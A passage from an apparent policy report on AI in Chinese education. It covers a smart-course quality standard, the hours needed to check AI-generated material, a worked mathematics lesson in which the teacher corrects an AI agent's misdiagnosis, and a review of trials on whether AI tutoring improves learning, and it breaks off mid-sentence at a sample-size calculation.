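Xu's definition is not detailed enough for judging a finished course. Fudan University's centre for teaching development has published a more practical standard, *FD-QM 高等教育智慧课程质量标准及注释（第三版）* (2025). The centre first developed it for online courses with the American organisation Quality Matters. The third edition covers smart courses and has 33 indicators in eight groups, worth 80 points in total.

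| Group | Points | A useful check for a smart MOOC |
|---|---|---|
| Course overview | 10 | Learners know how they may use AI in assignments and how to declare it |
| Learning objectives | 12 | At least 80% describe something that a test or task can measure |
| Assessment | 13 | Automatic feedback explains mistakes as well as marking them |
| Teaching materials | 12 | AI-generated items name the platform that produced them |
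| Course activities | 11 | Learners know when the teacher will reply and what the AI will do |
| Technology | 7 | Each tool helps learners to reach an objective |
| Learning support | 7 | Videos have captions or a transcript |
| Production | 8 | Videos longer than 15 minutes have breaks or questions |

The distribution of points is sensible, with objectives and assessment together worth 25 and technology only 7. Reviewers are also told not to reward a course for having more tools. For the binary search lecture, "find a name in a sorted list and explain each step" is a better objective than "understand binary search" because the team can write a task for it and the tutor can give feedback on it.

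Fudan's centre wrote the standard for courses that mix online and classroom teaching, but it considers many of the indicators suitable for MOOCs too. A MOOC team would have to replace the parts about classroom sessions. The terminology also seems unsettled, since the published text still contains a drafter's question about whether to replace "digital and intelligent" with a single merged term.

A more serious gap is accuracy. One indicator has reviewers judge how well the materials support the objectives, but not the quality of their content. No indicator requires the team to test a sample of the tutor's answers, publish the completion rate or show that students learned anything. This limit is reasonable because the standard covers course design, but a smart MOOC could score 80 out of 80 even if its tutor regularly gave wrong answers.

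A university that uses the standard for smart MOOCs should therefore add its own conditions. Subject experts should approve every script and test question before release. The team should test the tutor the same way as a textbook assistant, and include some questions whose answers are not in the course. Learners need a button for reporting errors, and a named person should handle the reports. The university should also publish how many people start the course, reach the halfway point and finish.

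Outside reviewers would also help. The 2026 forum programme of 长三角高校教师教学发展联盟, an alliance of teaching centres in the Yangtze delta, lists Jiang Yulong as executive deputy director of Fudan's teaching centre. Jiang, a professor of integrated circuits, also leads one of Fudan's smart courses. Someone who has built such a course is well placed to write a practical standard, but Fudan should not be the only judge of its own courses.

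### How many hours of checking?

A model may take a few hours to generate the material for a course, so the time people need to check it will probably determine how fast a team can work. Suppose the computational thinking course has 48 videos of 12 minutes each, with five knowledge points per video. The model proposes three links and writes ten questions for each point. A checker needs four minutes per minute of script and one and a half minutes per minute of finished video.

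| Material | Number | Checking time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge points | 240 | 3 minutes | 12 |
| Proposed links | 720 | 1 minute | 12 |
| Lecture scripts | 48 | 48 minutes | 38.4 |
| Presenter videos | 48 | 18 minutes | 14.4 |
| Test questions | 2,400 | 2 minutes | 80 |
| Sample answers from the tutor | 500 | 3 minutes | 25 |
| **Total** | | | **181.8** |

One person could do this in about four and a half weeks of full-time work. Few professors have that much free time, but a lecturer and two good doctoral students could finish it over a summer. These times are guesses, and a proof or long calculation would take much longer than two minutes.

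Test questions account for 44% of the hours. Writing five per point instead of ten would save 40 hours, but a learner who makes a few mistakes could then run out of new questions before reaching the 90% threshold. The team would do better to reuse questions it has already checked from the old MOOC.

One round of checking will not catch everything. If 3% of the generated questions have a serious fault, the course starts with 72 bad ones, and a checker who spots 90% of them leaves about seven. A second full check would take another 80 hours. It takes less work to look at the test answers of the first few hundred learners. If the strongest students get a question wrong more often than the weakest, the answer key is probably incorrect.

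Converting a tenth of the 12,500 MOOCs that China had in 2019 would take about 227,000 hours of checking, or around 130 people working for a year, which is manageable nationally. The difficulty is that each course needs experts in its own subject, since a specialist in thermodynamics can't check a course on contract law.

The work also continues after release. If the supplier changes the tutor's model twice a year and the team repeats the 500 sample questions each time, retesting takes 50 hours a year. Within four years, the team will have spent more time retesting the tutor than checking the whole course before launch.

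## Teaching a lesson with an AI system

A classroom teacher can correct an AI system's mistake while pupils are still looking at it, which the team behind a MOOC cannot do. Human-machine teaching can therefore start with less testing than a smart MOOC or a digital textbook needs. But the teacher takes over much of the checking, and usually has to do it between lessons.

### Before, during and after class

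Article 7 of the action plan covers lesson preparation, teaching and follow-up work. The Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners want AI to lighten teachers' workload, make them more efficient and improve lessons. Improving lessons can conflict with the other two aims, because a teacher who reads AI output carefully saves less time.

According to 陈, Zhou Dawang spoke of building a "teacher–machine–student" model (师—机—生) when the ministry presented the plan in April. Hunan has since adopted almost the same phrase. Zhou's phrase does not appear in the national plan's Chinese text, which uses the broader term 人机协同, "human-machine coordination". Under the teacher–machine–student model, the teacher can watch the pupils and try out the system, but may never see the messages between a pupil and the system.

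A national guide for teachers, *教师生成式人工智能应用指引*, describes uses of generative AI in more practical detail than the plan does, and Xiamen's education bureau lists the same uses in a reference table. The table below applies these uses to the three stages.

| Task | The system receives | The system produces | The teacher decides | The teacher checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: analysing the class | Homework, quiz results, participation records | A report on shared gaps and individual weaknesses | Which gaps matter for this lesson | Whether the evidence supports the diagnosis |
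| Before: planning | Topic, textbook pages, class report, preferred methods | A draft plan, slides and exercises | The aim, examples and order | Facts, difficulty and answer keys |
| During: interaction | Pupils' answers and questions | Hints, feedback and a summary of results | When to use the system and when to stop | Misleading replies and pupils who are stuck |
| After: marking | Pupils' work and the marking criteria | Provisional marks and comments | Final marks on open-ended work | Unusual methods and misread handwriting |
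| After: follow-up | The day's results | Homework by level and a new diagnosis | Who needs help in person | Whether the new results contradict the old diagnosis |

The guide prohibits teachers from using AI output without reviewing it. They may not use automatic marks for essays, artwork or other open-ended work as the final assessment. They must also rehearse the technical steps and prepare an alternative in case the system fails, which for many lessons could be a printed worksheet.

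Teachers often start preparing a lesson by writing a prompt. In a set of training slides, 王 (2025) tells the model to act as an experienced specialist in primary mathematics, then explains that the user is preparing a demonstration lesson on area with interactive activities. To get a plan that suits a particular class, the teacher should add the textbook pages and the pupils' recent mistakes.

Teachers may not have to write prompts. In Zhejiang, a provincial service called "AI会学" works inside the office software teachers already use, according to 环球网's *目光投向老师 AI重置教室* (2026). It recognises a teacher's subject and suggests suitable agents. English teachers at a Hangzhou primary school can add an agent to their slides in just over ten minutes.

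### One mathematics lesson from start to finish

Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026) describes a mathematics lesson at Beijing No. 13 Secondary School. Before the lesson, an AI agent analysed several weeks of data on each student's participation, homework and quiz results. Within minutes, it generated individual homework and question sequences for different levels, which teachers reviewed and refined before using.

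Xinhua does not name the topic, so the rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose 40 pupils are learning to solve equations with brackets, and one of their earlier homework questions was 7 − 2(x − 3) = 5.

| What the pupil does | Next line | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expands the bracket correctly | 7 − 2x + 6 = 5 | 4 |
| Gets the last sign wrong | 7 − 2x − 6 = 5 | −2 |
| Multiplies only the x | 7 − 2x − 3 = 5 | −½ |
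| Subtracts 2 from 7 first | 5(x − 3) = 5 | 4 |

Twenty-four pupils answered 4, ten answered −2, four answered −½ and two left the question blank. An agent given only the final answers would count 24 pupils as able to solve such equations. But some of them may have subtracted first, which breaks the order of operations but happens to give the right answer here. Educators told Xinhua that current systems may struggle to assess students' reasoning in some mathematics problems, so an agent could plausibly make this mistake even when pupils submit their working.

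The agent proposes two question sets, one on expanding brackets for 16 pupils and one with harder equations, such as 3(x + 2) − 2(x − 1) = 10, for the other 24. This division would make sense if the diagnosis were right.

**The teacher's correction.** The teacher looks through a few exercise books from the stronger group and finds the line 5(x − 3) = 5 in two of them. She adds an opening question for everyone, 8 − 2(x − 3) = 4. The four methods now give different answers: 5, −1, ½ and 3⅔.

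In class, pupils spend five minutes on the opening question and enter their answers. Three pupils from the stronger group answer 3⅔, so the teacher moves them to the other set. She then asks the class to put x = 5 into −2(x − 3), which gives −4. The correct expansion, −2x + 6, also gives −4, but −2x − 6 gives −16. Pupils can use the same substitution to check their own work.

For the next 15 minutes, pupils work through their sets on paper and use the screen only to enter answers or ask for a hint. This should keep screen time within the recommended 30% of the lesson. Meanwhile, the teacher sits with the three pupils she moved and asks the other two why they left the homework blank. One may have been ill, which the agent could not detect from blank answers.

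If the agent wrote six new homework questions for each of the 40 pupils, the teacher would have 240 to check, which would take four hours at one minute each. Checking three versions of six questions would take 18 minutes. "Personalised" homework is therefore most practical when the system chooses from questions a teacher has already checked. The first question should ask pupils to write out the line they get after expanding the bracket, so the next diagnosis has better evidence.

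Teachers in other subjects have different things to check. Zhang Meiya, who also teaches at No. 13, worked with the system on case studies about smart-home privacy disputes and AI-generated fake news for a lesson on citizens' rights and responsibilities. Such a lesson has no answer key, but the teacher has to check that the facts and the law in each case are right.

### Programming in Harbin and a school with 72 pupils

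Harbin Institute of Technology uses AI at every stage of an introductory programming course, as Su, Xu and Wang describe in *Innovation of Teaching and Learning Scenes and Models Empowered by Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Before class, lecturers use it to generate lesson plans, case studies and quiz questions. During class, an AI companion helps run activities, students can ask questions about a screenshot, and speech recognition turns the lecture into a mind map. After class, a virtual assistant answers repetitive questions and the platform reports on students' progress.

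Students in the course also now spend more effort describing a task precisely and reviewing the code they get back, because commercial coding assistants let them produce programs beyond their own level. Suppose a student asks for a C program to average two whole numbers, and the assistant writes one that divides their sum by 2. For 2 and 3, the program gives 2 instead of 2.5, because C drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another. No error message appears, so a student who doesn't know this rule may not notice the mistake.

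Most students reported that the tools helped them get past the beginner stage quickly. But about 10% relied on AI too heavily in their assignments, and about 20% could not fully understand the generated code or struggled to find errors in it. Su and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, closed-book programming tests at key stages, and no marks for daily homework. They also recommend that students defend open-ended projects in person.

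Removing homework marks is clever because students then gain nothing by handing in an answer they did not write, although some will probably stop doing the homework. Oral defences are harder to arrange, since ten minutes each for 200 students would take more than 33 hours.

In Zhejiang University's introductory AI course, students learn theory in the classroom and practise on an AI platform (李艳, 袁婧 et al., 2026).

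Qixi Town Central School, in the mountains of western Zhejiang, has 72 pupils in six classes. It joined a provincial project for small schools in autumn 2025, and pupils in grades four to six received their own devices. Its teachers use an AI blackboard from the company iFlytek, which copies handwriting to other screens, animates geometry and draws graphs of functions. 环球网 reports that the blackboard made lessons more efficient but gives no measurements. Chinese pupils normally study functions in secondary school, so the graphs are probably of little use to these pupils.

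Classes at Qixi average 12 pupils, so a teacher there needs automatic grouping or marking much less than one in Beijing does. At a minute and a half per exercise book, marking a whole class takes 18 minutes. A small school may benefit more from help with subjects for which it has no specialist, or from contact with other classes. Qixi has a partner school in Indonesia that uses the same blackboard in 13 courses, and the two schools are working towards regular joint lessons.

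The school's most distinctive project hardly needs AI. The campus has over 100 kinds of plants, and each child hangs a QR code on a favourite tree. The code links to a record of the child's life and growth. An official who counted only AI functions could easily overlook this project, although it is the lesson pupils are most likely to remember.

### Assistant, tutor or presenter

As the teacher's assistant, AI prepares material or does the first round of marking, and the teacher sees the output before acting on it. This is the easiest arrangement to introduce, because the teacher can discard a bad suggestion. Dong Yue, a programming teacher at Beijing No. 35 High School, told Xinhua that an agent now does the initial assessment of students' code, a task that used to require reading every program line by line. The time saved goes into planning and individual guidance. Like Oak's lesson-planning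 tool in Britain, though, this arrangement gives pupils no help at home.

An AI tutor can help many pupils at once, at any hour. Beijing Normal University's "Muduo intelligent teacher" project (木铎智能教师) aims to support independent study and to teach by prompting pupils to think. Su and colleagues cite work by the educational technologist Zhu Zhiting and others that divides this kind of learning into selecting, organising and integrating information. A tutor that writes out a full solution does the selecting and organising for the pupil, so in the lesson on brackets a better reply would be "try x = 5 in both expressions".

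Hangzhou No. 7 Middle School gives pupils similar help in art. Its system analyses the composition of their pictures and suggests colours, while the pupils keep control of the work. It also generates example pictures for them to compare with their own, and the teacher should watch for pupils who simply copy these.

An AI presenter can bring a specialist's explanation to a place that has no specialist. In 2023, a holographic double of a MOOC instructor taught a demonstration class with two lecturers from universities in western China and answered students' questions in real time. Students found the class refreshing, though the novelty of a hologram would probably impress most people. An AI presenter is most useful when nobody in the room knows the subject well, but then nobody there can correct its mistakes.

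For a teachers' competition in Hebei province, 河北省教育厅 (2026) excludes micro-lessons (videos usually no longer than ten minutes) if their makers used only generative AI or had an agent replace the teacher throughout. The rule applies to one category, which the entry form offers only to higher education. In another category, the education department encourages vocational teachers to work alongside "digital teachers".

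Chinese writers on human-machine teaching disagree about how much of the teacher's present role will remain. Su and colleagues expect teachers to become designers of learning, coaches and partners who explore a subject with their students. An essay in *高教资讯* (2026), a digest from the University of Jinan, goes further and predicts that whole-class teaching, which it treats as a product of the industrial age, will soon end and that learning will replace teaching as the centre of education.

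AI systems seem unlikely to replace classroom teaching in schools soon. In a class, pupils hear each other's mistakes, and an adult can notice when a child is upset. The national guide reserves the lead in moral education, emotional development and psychological support for teachers, and Article 7 is meant to improve classroom teaching, not end it.

For most schools, it makes sense to start with an assistant and then add a tutor that gives hints the teachers have already checked. An AI presenter is reasonable when the teacher in the room can discuss the topic or a specialist is available online.

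### Common failures and how to spot them

Wrong marking is easiest to notice when good pupils lose marks. Other warning signs are a low mark for an unusual but correct method, or different marks for the same answer submitted twice. Writing needs particular care, since educators told Xinhua that systems may misjudge some kinds, such as travel essays. Before relying on a system, a teacher could mark 20 pieces of work by hand, including a few with the right answer but the wrong method, and compare those marks with the system's.

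A mistaken diagnosis is harder to spot because the exercises that follow may test only the suspected weakness. If the system diagnoses a pupil as unable to expand brackets, it sets more brackets questions, and the results can't show that the real problem is, say, negative numbers. A pupil who repeats the same error through several sets, or who gets everything right but never moves on, may have been misdiagnosed. Every set should include a question or two on other skills, and the teacher should be able to overrule the diagnosis.

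Teachers may also accept the AI system's output without reading it, especially late in the evening. A teacher who approves 42 questions in under a minute has not read them. Other signs are identical comments on different pupils' work and a teacher who cannot explain why an exercise is in the lesson. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence, since the questions may be good. A head of department can learn more by picking three exercises and asking the teacher to solve them.

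The opposite problem is that checking the AI's work can take as long as the original task. Suppose a teacher needs an hour to mark 40 pieces of homework with six answers each. With AI, the teacher spends 15 minutes photographing the pages and correcting misread handwriting.

| How much the teacher checks | Time with AI | Time saved | Wrong marks left, if the system gets 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
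| All 40, at one minute each | 55 minutes | 5 minutes | Close to 0 |
| 10 of the 40 | 25 minutes | 35 minutes | About 9 of 12 |
| None | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 12 |

These times are guesses, but teachers can replace them with their own by timing the task for two weeks. Teachers may need to check only a sample of short numerical answers if pupils can challenge a mark. They will probably have to read every proof and essay, and the system is worth using for these only if its comments are better than the ones the teacher would have had time to write.

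### Training and examining teachers

Article 5 of the action plan calls for a national standard for teachers' AI literacy, training suited to different posts and levels, and tests set in realistic teaching situations. Teacher-training courses, the qualification examination and certification must all cover AI. CGTN put the examination in its headline, *China to include AI in teacher exams and transform education system* (2026). Adding AI to the examination could have a strong effect, because candidates study what they expect to be tested on, but the plan gives no start date, syllabus or share of the marks.

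A new entrance examination also does not help teachers who are already qualified. They depend on in-service training and on the large-scale assessments that Article 5 encourages local authorities and schools to run.

Some of the guidance already exists. 浙江省教育厅 (2025) issued separate trial AI literacy frameworks for school and university teachers in August 2025. The ministry's advisory committee on digital teaching revised its AI guidelines for vocational colleges after the action plan came out. The new edition, *职业院校人工智能应用指引* (2026), has separate parts on AI teaching models and on teachers' ability to teach with AI.

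Teachers need more practice in finding faults than in writing prompts, which is the easy part of the training and will matter less as more tools work like Zhejiang's. They can also rehearse with AI before they use it in class. The national guide suggests having a model play a pupil or a parent, so that a teacher can practise difficult questions and conversations without risk to a real child.

A good test would give teachers ten minutes to find five hidden faults in an AI-generated lesson plan. One fault could be a wrong answer key. Another could be a question like 7 − 2(x − 3) = 5, where a wrong method gives the right answer. A teacher who writes an excellent prompt but finds only one of the five faults is not ready to use the system with a class.

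## Measuring whether AI teaching improves learning

A teacher may be good at finding faults in AI-generated lesson plans and still have pupils who learn no more than before. To find out whether AI teaching improves learning, researchers have to compare pupils who had it with similar pupils who had ordinary lessons. The best way is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign the AI system at random so that the groups differ at the start only by chance.

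Reports often mix up three possible benefits of AI teaching. Pupils may do better while they are using the tool, they may do better later in an exam without it, or their teacher may save time. A system can deliver any one without the others. For example, a chatbot that writes pupils' homework will raise their homework scores, but they may learn less.

Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

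### Trials in Chinese schools and universities

The largest of the Chinese trials, *Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found that AI software did not significantly improve achievement. The trial randomly assigned 315 rural primary classes with 8,647 pupils to use AI software that chose exercises for each pupil, to use software without this personalisation, or to do educational activities with neither kind of software. The estimates were precise enough to rule out more than a trivial gain from the AI software. It did not help weak pupils more than strong ones, and pupils in the middle third may have done slightly worse with it than with the ordinary software.

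*Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech* (Loyalka, 2021), which appears to be the registry entry for the same trial, lists mathematics as the subject and April to June 2021 as the period of use. That was before ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about tutors that can explain a mistake in conversation. But it is relevant to Article 12's student profiles and recommended resources, because the software chose each child's next exercise. In India, however, adaptive software strongly improved middle-school pupils' mathematics and Hindi.

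*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a smaller experiment with newer AI in grade-ten physics at a Chinese high school. One group received AI-generated hints, and another received recommendations with the workbook's answers and explanations. The AI group gained an estimated 0.21 SD, but the margin of error runs from a small loss to a gain of about half an SD. The weakest third gained 0.67 SD with the AI hints and 0.74 SD with the workbook answers, so extra feedback of any kind may have helped them.

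The middle third of pupils did 0.54 SD worse with the workbook answers, while the AI hints caused no such loss. This suggests that hints are safer than full solutions, but the evidence is weak because two treatments were tested on three groups of pupils. With six results, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look significant by luck alone.

At university level, *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (Qin and Yu, 2025) compared an AI lecturer, similar to the agents in Tsinghua's MAIC, with a human teacher and with a MOOC that had a chatbot. Students with the AI lecturer felt more in control and finished sooner. Students who felt more in control also scored higher on the test, but this correlation may arise because more able students feel more in control.

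### What happened when pupils chose their own AI

The most worrying Chinese evidence comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which is not a randomised trial. It uses 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. By June 2025, about 80% of the students had started using AI, mostly general tools such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

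After six months of AI use, homework scores had risen by 18% and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam scores eventually fell by 24% for senior high school and 18% for university. The full loss took about two years to appear, so a one-term trial would have missed most of it.

About 81% of AI users seem to have had the AI do their homework. They finished it much faster than even the fastest students without AI and scored well on it, but then did badly in exams. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam results to them, so the poor results were probably caused by skipped practice rather than AI itself.

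There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Students chose whether to use AI and reported their own start dates. A student who was losing interest in school might have begun copying answers from a chatbot, but would have done worse anyway. The loss on monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a median student to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the loss is about half as large when measured within single subjects. Even 0.7 SD would be very large for a change in homework habits. If four-fifths of students lost a fifth of their marks, the county's average would have dropped by about 16%, which teachers should have noticed on comparable exams.

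Even a much smaller loss would matter. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* raises the possibility that losses from uncontrolled AI use could outweigh the gains from carefully designed tools. A school that introduces an approved AI tutor therefore also needs to know how its pupils use Doubao at home.

Two other registered trials could provide better evidence on this. In *Learning with Machines* (Chen, 2026), ninth-graders in eight rural schools had daily two-hour sessions with Doubao before the senior high school entrance examination. Each session began with a short test, followed by feedback, practice at an adjusted level, a summary and another test. The main outcome is performance on the real examination. *AI, Home Tutoring, and Primary School Students' Academic Performance* (2025) describes a Peking University trial of AI homework support in three counties of Shaanxi province,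 planned to run until July 2026. Neither registration includes results.

### Lessons from older rural programmes

For over twenty years, China has tried to use technology to improve teaching in villages. A 2004 reform connected good urban teachers with more than 100 million rural pupils. It resembled the later "dual-teacher" class, in which a remote teacher works with the one in the room. VoxChina's *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development* describes a study that found lasting benefits for education and earnings. Because the remote teachers were skilled humans, the study is weak evidence for Hunan's plan to use AI as the second teacher.

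*Computer Technology in Education* pooled several rural Chinese trials of early educational software and found gains in both mathematics and Chinese. The programmes worked better outside school hours, probably because they then added to lessons instead of replacing them.

Extra practice explains much of the measured gain from educational software. *Isolating the "Tech" from EdTech* (Ma, Fairlie and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of the computer from the effect of doing more exercises, in an experiment with over 4,000 rural children. The programme as a whole helped, but the software added little or nothing beyond what pupils would have gained from practising with pencil and paper. A supplier that compares its product with no extra practice can therefore report a real gain that worksheets would also have produced.

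Who runs a programme can matter as much as the software. Mo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Institutions, Implementation, and Program Effectiveness*, randomly assigned schools to receive software run by a charity, the same software run by a government agency, or no software. Achievement improved under the charity but not under the government agency. This is a problem for a national action plan, because success in a trial led by enthusiastic researchers may not continue when education bureaus take over. The ministry should test programmes with ordinary officials running them.

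### Better practice scores, worse exams

The best-known foreign trial took place in high school mathematics classes in Turkey. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that nearly a thousand students received one of two tutors based on GPT-4, or neither. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers. GPT Tutor was instructed to protect learning and gave hints that teachers had designed.

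Practice scores rose by 48% with GPT Base and by 127% with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss, but its advantage in practice also disappeared. Practice scores can therefore rise with an AI tool without students learning more mathematics.

The same gap can appear at university. In a course on mathematical proof, *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) reports average homework scores of 99.6% with an AI tutor and 96.6% without, but no significant difference in the midterm exams. Both groups were close to full marks on the homework, so it was too easy to show much about the tutor's effect.

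Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found more encouraging results with ordinary ChatGPT. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Students with access scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, both times without AI.

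The fixed time may explain much of the contrast with the Chinese county. The undergraduates could not gain much free time by letting ChatGPT write the essay, and most stayed for the full 35 minutes, whereas teenagers at home can finish early and do something else. The undergraduates who had AI write for them submitted much better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later. There were probably fewer than ten of them, so this result is only suggestive.

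| Setting | While using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school, GPT Base | Practice scores up 48% | Exam scores down 17% |
| Turkish high school, GPT Tutor | Practice scores up 127% | Little or no loss |
| Chinese county, students' own tools (not randomised) | Homework scores up 18% | Monthly exam scores down 20% |
| University course on proof | Homework 99.6% against 96.6% | No significant difference |
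| American undergraduates, 35 minutes | Essay quality up 0.34 SD | Test a week later up 0.21 SD |

Contractor and Reyes also identified six experiments that steered learners towards different uses of the same tool. In four of them, learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests when the AI explained or gave hints instead of giving answers. The models in many of these studies are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes as tutors but are better at doing a pupil's homework, so better models won't necessarily improve learning.

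### Trials with teachers and tutors involved

The strongest positive evidence comes from a trial of AI tools that university lecturers designed themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,200 students in applied science, mathematics and technology over three semesters. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using AI immediately and which would wait a term. Lecturers built coaching agents, practice tools, simulations and role-play exercises, with technical help from the researchers.

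Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD in the student-level analysis and 0.26 SD in the class-level analysis. The student-level effect could plausibly be between 0.06 and 0.59 SD, from barely noticeable to very large. A lecturer who builds a practice tool and also sets the exam may unintentionally have students practise what the exam will cover. But even the lower end of the range is a gain, so the trial is hard to dismiss.

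In a second university trial, by contrast, Jing Liu and colleagues found in October 2026 that access to a course's AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in the online course system by 0.90 SD, according to Stanford SCALE's *Impact*, a list of education studies with AI-generated, human-reviewed summaries. Final grades often include homework and participation, so they measure learning less cleanly than a closed-book exam does.

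Li and colleagues believe their trial succeeded because lecturers, who know their own students, could design and adjust the tools. If they are right, that supports the plan's idea of building local applications on national models, and it is a reason not to give every school the same finished tutor. However, they did not compare the lecturers' tools with a centrally designed one, so their explanation remains a reasonable guess.

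Human tutors can also check an AI's work. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025), reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. An AI model drafted chat messages for mathematics tutoring, and human tutors supervised them. Pupils in the AI group then solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The trial was small and exploratory, and it tested Google's own model, but it measured success on new problems rather than satisfaction.

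*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review of studies on learning mathematics with generative AI, found an average gain of 0.68 SD when AI supplemented ordinary teaching and 0.09 SD when it replaced the teacher. This fits the advice to introduce AI as an assistant first, but the two averages come from different studies, with different pupils and tests. Trials that assigned individual pupils at random found an average gain of 0.35 SD, which is probably a better guide than 0.68 to what a new tool might achieve.

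### Does AI save teachers time?

iFlytek's Sparklight assistant handles lesson planning, assessment, administration and messages to parents. Nie Xiaolin, a co-founder and senior vice-president of the company, said trial data showed that it made lesson preparation 60% more efficient, cut routine administration by 60–80% and saved each teacher four to seven hours a week. Xinhua's *China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models* (2026) reports these company figures without giving the number of teachers or the length of the trial, or mentioning a comparison group.

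"60% more efficient" could mean that teachers prepare 60% more material in an hour, which cuts an hour's work to 37.5 minutes, or that preparation takes 60% less time, which cuts it to 24 minutes. For a teacher who spends eight hours a week on preparation and three on routine administration, the total saving would be between 4.8 and 7.2 hours. The company's figures are therefore consistent with each other at that workload, but this does not show that they are true.

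The evidence from individual teachers is also weak. In Beijing Daily's *从“海淀样本”看AI如何助力基础教育进化* (2026), Zhu Hang, an English teacher, says preparation that used to take a week now takes a day with the Haidian district's "Zhiqi" (智启) system. But people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In an experiment that Contractor and Reyes cite, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, though today's tools may well save programmers time.

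To confirm iFlytek's figures, an outside team could:

- randomly choose which teachers get Sparklight now and which get it a month later;
- have both groups record their working time for two weeks before the start and throughout the month;
- count time spent writing prompts, checking output and correcting mistakes;
- ask experienced teachers to rate lesson plans from both groups without knowing which used AI;
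- ask what teachers did with any time they saved.

Such a trial need not be large. If weekly hours typically vary by three hours from teacher to teacher, about ten teachers in each group would be enough to detect a saving of four hours. If they vary by five hours, the trial would need about 25 in each group. A saving as large as iFlytek claims would be easy to confirm if it is real. But the trial would show only that teachers had gained time, and finding out whether pupils learned more would need a separate test.

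### The ministry's study of 100,000 people

The ministry says it is collecting its own evidence through a long-term study that follows about 100,000 people to assess how intelligent technologies affect traditional teaching. Zhou Dawang described the study at the April press conference, 陈 reports. The article calls it an educational "social experience" (社会经验), most likely a slip for "social experiment" (社会实验). Chinese researchers were already using the latter term in 2022, when *智慧教育资讯* (2022), a newsletter from a ministry research base in Beijing, published a special issue on AI in education.

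The ministry does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Zhou did not explain how it chose the participants, when the study began, what the researchers measure or whether there is a comparison group. Although the study is called an "experiment", the method Zhou described is a tracking survey (跟踪调研), which may not include a comparison group.

With a random sample of 100,000 people, the ministry could estimate the share of people who use AI to within about 0.3 percentage points. But comparing users with non-users could still mislead, as in Japan's textbook survey, because the keenest teachers may adopt AI first. Surveying more people would not correct this.

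The ministry could fix this fairly cheaply by adding a randomised trial. It could choose a group of schools in the study that all want a particular tool, then give the tool to a random half for the first year and to the rest afterwards. The existing tracking would show what happened to both groups over several years. Article 7 of the plan already calls for "evidence-based" research on AI teaching, but not for trials. Article 11's assessment system for agents would not measure what pupils learn.

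### How to design a fair test

A trial that compares a digital tutor with nothing measures the combined effect of the tutor and the extra study time. VoxDev describes a six-week after-school AI programme in nine Nigerian secondary schools. Pupils in such a programme might improve simply because they spend longer on the subject, so the comparison group should have an after-school class too. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more precise comparison, in a Python course for high school students in Taipei. Both groups had the same lessons and chatbot, and only the order of the practice problems differed. Such a trial can show whether personalisation helps, but not whether the chatbot does.

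**Researchers should assign pupils or classes at random.** If teachers decide who gets the tool, they may choose the pupils they expect to benefit. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), science teachers in England first gave a 30-minute test. A separate platform then assigned each pupil at random, and the researchers locked the comparison group out of the relevant AI lessons for four weeks. This is a practical model for a quick school trial. However, pupils locked out of one product can still use another chatbot at home, so researchers should ask both groups about their other AI use.

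The main outcome should be a supervised exam, taken without AI, that the tool's developers have not seen. For the Doubao trial, Chen also plans to compare results by topic if marks for individual questions are available. If the AI teaching itself helped, pupils who had the sessions should have their largest advantage on the topics covered. An equal advantage on every topic might come from higher motivation or two hours of closer supervision.

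Surveys cannot replace exams as a measure of learning. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who did not use ChatGPT thought it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. In the trial across 19 universities, exam scores rose while course satisfaction did not change significantly.

**Work out how many classes are needed.** Suppose a province wants to know whether an AI tutor raises mathematics scores by at least 0.2 SD. It needs to choose two further numbers. The significance level, usually 5%, is the risk of announcing an effect when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting the effect if it really is 0.2 SD. In the formula below, these two choices become 1.96 and 0.84:

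pupils per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

The 2 at the front accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. The effect size is squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pupils.

This is enough if chance assigns each pupil separately. But pupils in one class share a teacher, a timetable and often a similar level, so 40 classmates provide less information than 40 pupils from 40 schools. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and each class has 40 pupils, the province has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

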